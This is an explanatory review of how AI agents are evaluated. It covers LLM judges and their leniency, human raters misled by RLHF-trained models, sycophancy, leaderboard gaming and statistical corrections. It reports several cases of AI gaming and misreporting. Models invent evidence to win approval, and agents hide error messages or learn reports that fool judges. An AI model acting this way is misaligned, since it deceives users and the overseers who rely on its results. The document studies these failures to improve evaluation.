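| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

Each figure is an average over the 169 transcripts, which is why Claude Opus 5's F1 can be lower than both its precision and its recall.

Quite different judges could have an average F1 of about 65. One judge might always list the cheating command together with one innocent command, which scores 67 when a transcript contains one cheating command. That judge would be very useful to a human reviewer, who would have only two commands to check. Another judge might be exactly right on two thirds of the transcripts and completely wrong on the rest. Claude Opus 5 has an average recall of 73%, so it does miss a substantial share of the cheating.

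Every transcript in HackBench contains cheating, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a judge wrongly flags honest runs, which matters if most runs are honest. The natural cases may also be easier to detect than average, because people checked only the candidates that GPT-5.6 Sol had picked out. Any cheating it missed was left out of the benchmark, which could also inflate its own measured recall.

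### Are judges already as good as people?

One objection is that people make mistakes too, and that LLM judges are improving quickly. Two experts agreed on only 89.3% of a set of runs in AgentRewardBench. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% on average. The 97.0% agreement in CUA-Universe is excellent by that standard, though some tasks are easier to judge than others.

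Rosset and colleagues compared how well their judge, the Universal Verifier, agreed with human labels and how well human annotators agreed with each other on the same runs. The judge's kappa with the outside labels was 0.58, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.53–0.57. When annotators read the judge's explanation, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure because the judge had identified something they had missed, though they may also have deferred to it. Kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.39 before they saw its verdict and 0.63 afterwards. The lower figure would mean that the judge agrees with annotators less than they agree with each other.

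Some of the model judges' apparent errors are on cases where people disagree. In *ScopeBench* (2026), five people and a model judged whether agents had stayed within the limits of a security task. The five people were unanimous on 68 of 100 runs, and the model agreed with them on 67 of those. The model reported violations in nine runs where most of the people saw none, but in eight of those, one or two people had also seen a violation.

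Judges can also be accurate enough to compare two versions of an agent. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) tested whether a memory system helped an agent on WebVoyager. The improvement was 15.52 points according to the judge and 15.53 according to people, who labelled a sample of 50 runs for each version. The match is partly luck with samples that small, but there was no sign of a large bias in the judge.

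Judges are fairly consistent when they repeat an assessment. Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times, and the agents' success rates varied by a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. This consistency helps in comparing agents only if the judge is equally lenient towards each of them, and Li found that judges often are not. On AgentRewardBench, all 15 automatic evaluators were more likely to pass failed runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four agents, than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and less likely to pass failures by Llama 3.3, the weakest.

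The same pattern appeared in code when Li had three judges assess patches from eight versions of the coding agent OpenHands. The better a version did on the tests, the more often the judges passed its patches that had failed the tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. Suppose an old version and a new version each succeed half the time, and a judge passes all successes, 10% of the old version's failures and 20% of the new version's. The judge's pass rate would be 55% for the old version and 60% for the new one, and repeating the assessment wouldn't remove the difference.

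Li used test results as the ground truth for code, but tests sometimes reject valid patches. If strong agents write more of these wrongly rejected patches, some of the judges' extra leniency toward those agents was correct. That explanation doesn't apply to AgentRewardBench, where experts supplied the labels, but its four agents alone are too few to establish a trend.

### Comparing the repairs

Giving the judge access to the end state fixes the most obvious problem. In the refund example, a judge that could open the customer's account would see that the money had gone to store credit. Someone still has to decide what the judge should look for. The programs that *SCALECUA* (2026) used to check the final state of computer tasks agreed with experts on only 82.5% of 160 runs. Extra information can also make a judge worse. GPT-4o mini's precision was 64.5% when Lù and colleagues gave it only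 a screenshot of the final page, and 62.1% when they added a text outline of the page. Newer models may handle both inputs better. The judge still needs the transcript to catch cheating.

Specific rubrics have more direct support. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of their improvement in kappa. Models often added requirements the user had never stated, or penalized one mistake under several criteria. If the judge wrote the rubric after seeing the run, it tended to tailor the criteria to what the agent had done. Rosset and colleagues therefore had the model write the rubric before seeing the run and made the criteria independent of one another. However, a rubric can't determine what the evaluator wants. In one of Li's comparisons of customer-service agents, a judge reversed a nine-point difference because it penalized a procedural habit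 that the benchmark ignored. Whether that was an error depends on whether the shop cares about the procedure.

A judge from a different model family may not share the agent's blind spots or favour its style. The design in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) includes a second, adversarial judge, and a different model to settle disagreements. This seems sensible, but the study doesn't isolate the benefit of changing families. Li's results suggest that the benefit is limited, because the judges in the OpenHands test came from at least two companies and were all more lenient towards stronger agents. A majority vote among them would keep that bias.

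Calibrating a judge on human labels can correct its leniency even if nobody knows the cause. People label a sample of runs, and the evaluator uses the labels to choose a better cut-off or to correct the reported success rate. The labelled runs need to come from the version of the agent under evaluation. When Li used a judge's error rates on an old version of a coding agent to correct its score for the new version, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. The correction magnifies any change in the judge's error rates between versions, so reusing old labels may give a less accurate result than not correcting at all.

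## Human judges and how they are misled

Calibrating a model judge on human labels only works if the labels are right. In the refund example, one reviewer might open the customer's account and find the store credit, while another reads the agent's closing message and clicks thumbs-up, and both verdicts would count as human labels.

The first reviewer had more time and better evidence, and knew where to look. Judges also do better when they don't know which system produced the work and are rewarded for being right, whatever their verdict. Judging this way is slow and expensive, so developers who need many thousands of ratings usually settle for quick approval.

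### Three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens to hurried judges when a model is trained for approval. The study used models with 7 billion parameters and two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve an algorithm problem.

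They trained each model by reinforcement learning on a stand-in for human approval. For reading, they tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and a more general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

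People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, who could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

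| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. The evaluators spent slightly more time on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so reduced effort can't explain the rise either.

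The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easier to find because the code was tidier.

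Even before the training, the reading evaluators got more than 40% of their verdicts wrong, when guessing would have got 50% wrong. They had three minutes, but a passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read.

Researchers also dispute what the training shows. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages to about a tenth of their length. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward only how an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used the general reward model, this time with full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

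Wen's team defends the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They argue that cutting long texts is common in training, and that real raters with limited time can't check a long article either. The second point seems true of many raters, but a model that can't see the relevant part of the passage can't learn to answer correctly, so it can learn little except persuasion. In ordinary training the model usually has the information it needs, so the reading experiment isn't good evidence about it.

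The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning must therefore have mattered too. They reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study. The programming result also looks more reliable. The code had cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues concede in the LessWrong version that this truncation probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

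### Confidence and flattery

Raters also tend to mistake confidence for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully labelled some answers themselves for comparison.

The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers labelled fewer in the cautious answers, which were shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their labels aren't perfectly neutral.

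Another group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score much more than getting a fact wrong. Assertiveness and overall score had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive. A flaw in one quality also seems to affect how raters judge others. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different question, the raters marked it as less factual, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the question.

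An explanation can mislead in a similar way if it gives only one side. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) showed people AI answers, half of which were wrong, and participants had an incentive to judge them correctly. It measured what share of the answers they accepted were wrong. This share was lowest when the explanation covered both the merits and the faults of an answer. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 25 people per type of explanation, but two-sided explanations are easy for an evaluator to try.

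Naveed and Fain (2026) compared users' ratings with a model's reliability in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to act as an "objective" assistant and as two flattering ones, and used the model without special instructions as a baseline. On a benchmark in which a simulated user keeps pushing a wrong answer, the objective assistant was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the more flattering of the other two 8.7%.

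About 400 people then each used one of the assistants, either to discuss a policy question or to get feedback on an email. They rated the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Ratings of the baseline and flattering assistants did not differ significantly, despite the large difference in accuracy under pressure.

These users weren't checking facts, and there may be no right answer to whether a four-day week should be standard. Still, a developer who had only the satisfaction ratings would have dropped the most reliable assistant. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between assistants, but Naveed and Fain had a language model grade them.

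### When the rater sees only part of the work

Careful raters can also reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see everything the agent did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that installs software and can hide any error messages. The rater sees only a log of the commands' output, not the commands themselves.

The numbers in this example are invented. The installation works half the time. The user values a working installation at 6, an untouched computer at 0 and a failure with a visible error message at −4. A failure with a hidden error message is worth −6, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. An agent that shows its errors is worth (6 − 4)/2 = 1 on average, and an agent that hides them is worth (6 − 6)/2 = 0.

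A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hides its errors. A hidden failure leaves no message, so the rater can't distinguish it from a case where the agent never tried to install the software. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that a missing message means a hidden failure. The rater then values such a log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2, and the agent that hides its errors gets an average rating of (6 − 1.2)/2 = 2.4. The agent that shows its errors averages 1, so using these ratings trains the agent to hide errors.

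With these numbers, hiding gets the better rating unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds. A rater who knew that the agent always hid its errors would recognize every missing message as a failure and give the right rating.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up something valuable to prove that it did the work. Their analogy is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

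They prove that at least one of these problems must occur under fairly general conditions. Suppose the same events always look the same to the rater, and training finds a behaviour that looks best but isn't. Then the rater overestimates this behaviour by more than one that is truly best but doesn't look it, or the trained behaviour achieves less than the truly best one and the rater underestimates it by less.

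If developers know what raters can see and how they interpret a missing message, they can correct for some of this in training. The correction led to the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these to luck. Sometimes the ratings can't contain the necessary information. For example, successes look the same to raters whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no number of ratings can show whether the user objects to the suppression itself.

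Another option is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (2025) describes a simulated shopping experiment in which people rate an assistant once they know something about how things turned out. The buyers can also return the item, which gives a measure of regret that doesn't depend on their first impression.

### Approval as a public score

Preference leaderboards rank models by quick approval. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that visitors to Chatbot Arena write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and pick the more helpful one. Their votes feed into a score like the Elo ratings used in chess. Hiding the models' names prevents favouritism, but visitors can vote without checking whether either answer is true.

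*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

The leaderboard's operators objected that the versions may differ in quality, so the best one's higher score may be partly deserved. This is a fair objection to the simulation, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports gains on the real site from submitting identical or nearly identical versions. When the versions are identical, the gain comes from luck, as it did for the best of the shop's thirty agents.

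Voters may also favour long or heavily formatted answers. Chatbot Arena's operators have corrected for this by adding style to the model that turns votes into scores. In simplified form, the log-odds that A beats B become

(skill of A − skill of B) + w × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer).

The votes determine w, and the ranking uses only the skill terms. Real corrections also cover formatting, such as headings and lists.

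This removes the advantage of length on average, but it can't remove the advantage of features nobody has measured, such as flattery or invented statistics. Some of the advantage it removes may also be deserved, because longer answers sometimes explain more. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, answers in more complex language contained fewer factual errors, according to the researchers' own labels.

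### Misjudging one's own results

People can misjudge even their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The trial randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

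METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The results appear in Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

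Both newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI probably helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but can't say by how much.

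The follow-up makes the 2025 slowdown a poor guide to current tools, but it has less bearing on the finding that developers misjudged their own speed. METR (2025) already considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". But as of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared beliefs with measured times for the same people, so the evidence for this lesson comes from 16 developers.

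Reports of very large gains deserve some suspicion. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

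A developer may also be right about their own speed but not notice the extra work for colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 companies and found that AI raised coding productivity. But with AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so not all of the gain reached the finished software.

A newer design measures what people achieve with different AI models in a fixed time, so it doesn't depend on anyone's impression or require anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up doesn't show how much either model helps compared with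 no AI.

### Experts with an hour per comparison

The benchmark *GDPval* (2025) comes much closer to independent judgement. For 220 professional tasks, experts in the relevant occupation were given the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by models. They ranked the work and explained their choices in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

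Two experts agreed 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that one piece of work really is better, we can estimate how often a single expert picks it. Call this probability q. Two experts who judge independently agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71,

which gives q ≈ 0.82. A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. If the experts disagree because they value different things, however, no number of votes will reveal a correct answer.

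GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five points less often than experts agreed with each other. The same calculation, with the same assumptions, implies that the grader would pick the worse work in about 25% of comparisons, compared with 18% for an expert. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses model judges on GDPval tasks, and three of them agreed with each other 72–77% of the time. This agreement is not evidence that they are as good as experts, because models can share the same mistakes.

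Comparing two reports doesn't show whether either is good enough to use, since the better one may still be unusable. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) instead judge freelance projects by whether a client would accept the work. This is closer to the decision made by the maintainers who reviewed agents' patches. Clients, like those maintainers, may reject acceptable human work, so this standard needs a golden baseline too.

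Epoch AI applies a similar standard to its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, judging models by what it would expect of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, met the employee standard.

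Epoch knows what it wants from these tasks better than an outside expert could, so its verdicts are unusually close to the target. But its staff have a stake in the result, because they are judging attempts to automate their own jobs.

### Is an independent judge just another proxy?

Strictly speaking, yes. A reviewer can misunderstand what the person who set the task wanted, or miss a mistake.

Some human judgements are much better evidence than others. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit. The study therefore compared hurried judgements with unhurried ones, and the unhurried ones are almost certainly more trustworthy on a question about a long passage.

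Evaluators can check how reliable their judges' verdicts are by giving some judges more time, more evidence or the case against the work. If many verdicts change, the original ones were unreliable. If experts have everything they ask for and still disagree, as the five mathematicians did over one of Aletheia's proofs, the task may not have a single right answer. The gap between the proxy and human judgement then depends partly on which expert the evaluator asks.

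Expert review may also be more reliable because it is slow. At an hour per comparison, few developers could use it to score millions of training attempts, so models have had less opportunity to learn what experts overlook. If a developer did train a model on expert verdicts, evaluators would need judges with even more time or better evidence to find out whether the model's work had improved.

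## Estimating the gap from a small number of human reviews

An evaluator with thousands of runs can score every run with an automatic check and have people review a random sample to estimate how often the check is wrong. In the calculations below, the "true" success rate is the share of runs that reviewers would accept if they reviewed every one.

### Sampling passes and fails separately

Suppose the shop ran its refund agent 1,000 times, and the database check passed 700 of them. The shop can afford 150 reviews, so it picks 100 passes and 50 fails at random. Reviewers accept 60 of the passes and 2 of the fails.

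Every good run either passed the check or failed it, so

true success rate = (share passing × share of reviewed passes accepted) + (share failing × share of reviewed fails accepted)

= 0.7 × 60/100 + 0.3 × 2/50 = 0.42 + 0.012 = 43.2%.

The gap is therefore 70 − 43.2, or about 27 points. Statisticians call this a *stratified* estimate because it divides the runs into groups (strata) and samples each group separately.

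Another random sample would have given a slightly different answer. If a group makes up a share W of all runs, and reviewers accept a share a of the n runs they review from it, the group adds W²a(1 − a)/n to the variance of the estimate. Here the total is

0.49 × 0.24/100 + 0.09 × 0.0384/50 ≈ 0.00125.

The square root is 0.035, so the standard error is about 3.5 points. The 95% interval runs from 36% to 50% for the success rate, and from 20 to 34 points for the gap.

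If the shop had ignored the check and reviewed 150 runs at random, the standard error would have been 4.0 points. Without the check's verdicts, it would have needed about 197 random reviews to match the stratified estimate, about 47 more than it used. Halving the standard error takes four times as many reviews. Comparing agents is harder, because two agents reviewed this way would have to differ by about 10 points before the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

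### Reviewing only passes or only suspicious runs

If the shop reviewed only passes, it might report the 60% acceptance rate as the agent's success rate, which would be far too high. Multiplying by the share of runs that passed gives 42%, only 1.2 points too low. But the shop can't know the error is that small without reviewing some fails. If reviewers would have accepted 30% of the fails, the true rate would be 51%. Some checks are that strict, such as the rule-based checks in AgentRewardBench, which passed only 55.9% of successful runs.

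METR's study of maintainers included few reviews of failing patches. If maintainers would have accepted a fifth of all failing patches, the unadjusted gap would have been about 27 points instead of 35.

Medical researchers have a similar problem. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that they usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test, so they learn how many positive results are right but not how many sick people the tests missed.

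Reviewing only suspicious runs can cause much larger errors. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of the 700 passes, and reviewers would accept 20 of those and 400 of the other 600. If the shop reviewed only flagged passes and applied their 20% acceptance rate to all passes, it would estimate a success rate of about 15%. If it assumed that every unflagged pass was good, it would get 63%. The solution is to treat flagged passes as a third group and sample all three:

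0.1 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 43.2%.

### Correcting for known error rates

Sometimes an evaluator already knows how often a judge makes mistakes, from runs that people labelled earlier. Call the share of good runs that the judge passes its *sensitivity*, q₁, and the share of bad runs that it fails its *specificity*, q₀. If the true success rate is θ, the judge's pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

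Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen introduced this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For example, if a judge passes 90% of good runs, 20% of bad ones and 55% of all runs, the true success rate is (0.55 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 50%.

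Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction because it still works when the success rate changes. Suppose the same judge assesses a new batch in which only 20% of runs are good. It passes 34% of them, and the formula returns 0.14/0.70 = 20%. A stratified estimate that reused the old acceptance rates would give 35%, which is too high because a pass is much less likely to be right when good runs are rare.

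The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs equally often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that the judge does better than random guessing. If the judge is only slightly better than guessing, J is small, and dividing by it greatly magnifies any error in the other numbers.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when it is better to ignore the judge and use the human labels directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that both must exceed about 85% for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from the human labels alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

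A few errors by the judge can also change the correction a lot when the thing being detected is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different reviews as similar or dissimilar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it called 5% of a large set similar, the corrected share would be about 2%. If it had made five mistakes on the 94 dissimilar pairs instead of three, the corrected share would be zero.

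An evaluator who has reviewed a sample of the current runs gains nothing from this formula and can easily misuse it. In the refund example, reviewers accepted 62 runs, of which 60 had passed the check, and rejected 88, of which 48 had failed it. Using 60/62 as the sensitivity and 48/88 as the specificity gives a success rate of 47.8%. That estimate is wrong because the shop reviewed one in six fails but one in seven passes. After correcting for that difference, the formula gives 43.2%, the same as the stratified estimate.

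### Error rates from the wrong model

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new runs as on the labelled ones. Training an agent against the judge can break this assumption. Suppose the shop trains a new agent to get passes from the judge in the example above. The new agent is no better at refunds, but it has learned to write reports that make the judge pass 60% of its failures:

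| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Good runs that the judge passes | 90% | 90% |
| Bad runs that the judge passes | 20% | 60% |
| Judge's pass rate | 55% | 75% |
| Corrected with the old agent's error rates | 50% | 79% |
| Corrected with the agent's own error rates | 50% | 50% |

The "corrected" 79% is further from the true success rate than the raw 75%, because dividing by a J of 0.7 increased an illusory improvement of 20 points to 29. If the new agent's pass rate had reached 95%, the formula would have given 107%, which is impossible, and the shop could at least have noticed the problem.

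Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can happen with ordinary released models too. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. It passed 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%, and the judge's raw pass rate was 69.9%. Correcting that pass rate with the judge's error rates on Qwen gave an accuracy estimate of 24.4%.

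Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected results put it 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49 points). The interval accounted for random variation in the questions and labels, but not for the mistake of using another model's error rates.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, a clear sign that the models should not share error rates. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but correcting both models with the same error rates still put Gemma 9 points behind when the models were practically tied. A similar J is therefore not enough to justify reusing error rates, especially when the models' true success rates are close.

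### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference*, a general way to combine many cheap predictions with a few reliable labels. For an average, such as a success rate, the method takes the judge's average over all runs and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the reviewed runs:

estimate = judge's average on all runs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on reviewed runs.

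Suppose the shop reviews 150 of its 1,000 runs at random, without sorting them into passes and fails first. By chance, 110 of the 150 had passed the check, slightly more than the expected 105. Reviewers accept 66 of the 110 passes and 2 of the 40 fails. The human success rate on these runs is 68/150, which is 28 points lower than the check's 110/150. Subtracting 28 points from the check's 70% pass rate on all 1,000 runs gives an estimated human success rate of 42%.

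With a poor judge, this can be less precise than using the human labels alone, because the judge's mistakes add noise. *PPI++* (2023) describes a refinement that gives the judge a weight λ, normally between 0 and 1:

estimate = human average on reviewed runs + λ × (judge's average on all runs − judge's average on reviewed runs).

If λ is 0, the judge has no influence on the estimate, and if λ is 1, the method is the same as the original. The refined method chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. In large samples, the estimate is essentially never less precise than one from human labels alone.

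For pass/fail verdicts, prediction-powered inference is almost the same as the stratified estimate. Setting λ to the difference between the acceptance rates for passes and fails, here 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, gives the same 43.5% as the stratified formula for these reviews. It also works with ratings and probabilities, and for statistics other than averages.

This method also works for the agent that learned to fool its judge, provided people review a random sample of that agent's own runs. They would find that the judge's pass rate was about 25 points too high, and the estimate would be near 50%. Every agent therefore needs a new set of reviews. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen for pass/fail verdicts.

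Labels from the right model don't guarantee an accurate estimate. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with about 240 labelled questions per model estimated Gemma's lead at 14 points, with a confidence interval that excluded the true lead of 4.8 points. A second judge gave similar results, but both estimates used the same labelled questions, so an unlucky selection might explain both errors.

### How much a judge saves

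The saving depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of purely human reviews that would be equally precise:

effective reviews = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where n is the number of reviewed runs, N is the number of all runs and ρ is the correlation between the judge and the reviewers. In the original refund example, ρ² is about 0.27, so 150 reviews are worth about 194. If ρ² were 0.6, they would be worth about 306.

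Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge whose ρ² is below about 0.2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each agent in a comparison. The evaluator must choose the runs for review at random and must not use them to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge will be more accurate on the reviewed runs than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

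Several 2026 studies adapt the method to preference votes like Chatbot Arena's. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68.34% of comparisons, so the study trained a classifier to predict where the two would agree and used it to filter GPT-5.2's verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers rankings in which earlier votes influence which models people compare next. Most earlier applications assumed no such influence.

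### What agreement can and can't establish

The error in a comparison depends on whether disagreements between the model judge and a person favour one side. Researchers often justify a model judge by reporting a high Cohen's kappa, which measures how often the two agree beyond chance, not which side their disagreements favour. A judge can therefore bias a comparison even when its kappa is above 0.60, conventionally called "substantial" agreement, or above 0.80, called "almost perfect".

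Suppose two agents each succeed in 500 of 1,000 runs. A judge is right about every run by the first agent, and its only errors on the second are passing 100 failures. The judge agrees with people on 95% of all runs, with a kappa of 0.90. Yet it gives the second agent a false 10-point lead, which an ordinary test would find highly significant.

Arawjo found the same problem in simulations. In one case with a kappa of 0.81, tests on the judge's raw verdicts falsely detected a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Arawjo concludes that researchers should correct a judge's verdicts however high the agreement is.

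Kappa also depends on how common success is. A judge that correctly labels 90% of good runs and 90% of bad runs has a kappa of 0.80 when half the runs are good, but only 0.43 when 5% are. Kappas from benchmarks of very different difficulty are therefore not comparable.

Disagreement among the reviewers limits every method in this section, because each treats the human verdict as correct. Suppose two reviewers assess the same 100 sampled passes, and one accepts 68 while the other accepts 52. Their verdicts imply success rates of 48.8% and 37.6%. The average is about 43% again, but the 3.5-point standard error doesn't include the difference between the reviewers, and having the same two people review another thousand runs wouldn't remove that difference. The shop needs more reviewers or a clearer rule for the cases they disagree on. Until then, it shouldn't draw conclusions from a gap of a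 few points.

### Dividing by a human baseline

METR divided agents' acceptance rates by its 68% golden baseline. This in effect applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the maintainers' reviews, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%, meaning that maintainers never accept a bad patch.

If maintainers accept some bad patches, the adjusted score is too high. They accepted about 40% of the agents' passing patches, and dividing by 0.68 implies that about 59% were good. If they also accept 10% of bad patches, the estimate becomes (0.40 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or about 52%. The estimated share of all attempts that were mergeable would then fall from 34% to about 30%, and the gap would grow from 24 points to about 28. An evaluator could measure how often maintainers accept bad patches by including some with known faults in the review.

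Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches as often as good human ones. Many of the merged human patches had already gone through review, so they may have been better than merging required. A barely acceptable agent patch might then have less than a 68% chance of acceptance, and the adjusted score would be too low.

### What a report of success should state

Readers need to know the denominator of the success rate. If 80 of the shop's 1,000 runs crashed and the shop left them out, 432 successes would give a rate of 47% instead of 43%. The report should also give the number of attempts per task and say whether one success was enough to count the task as completed.

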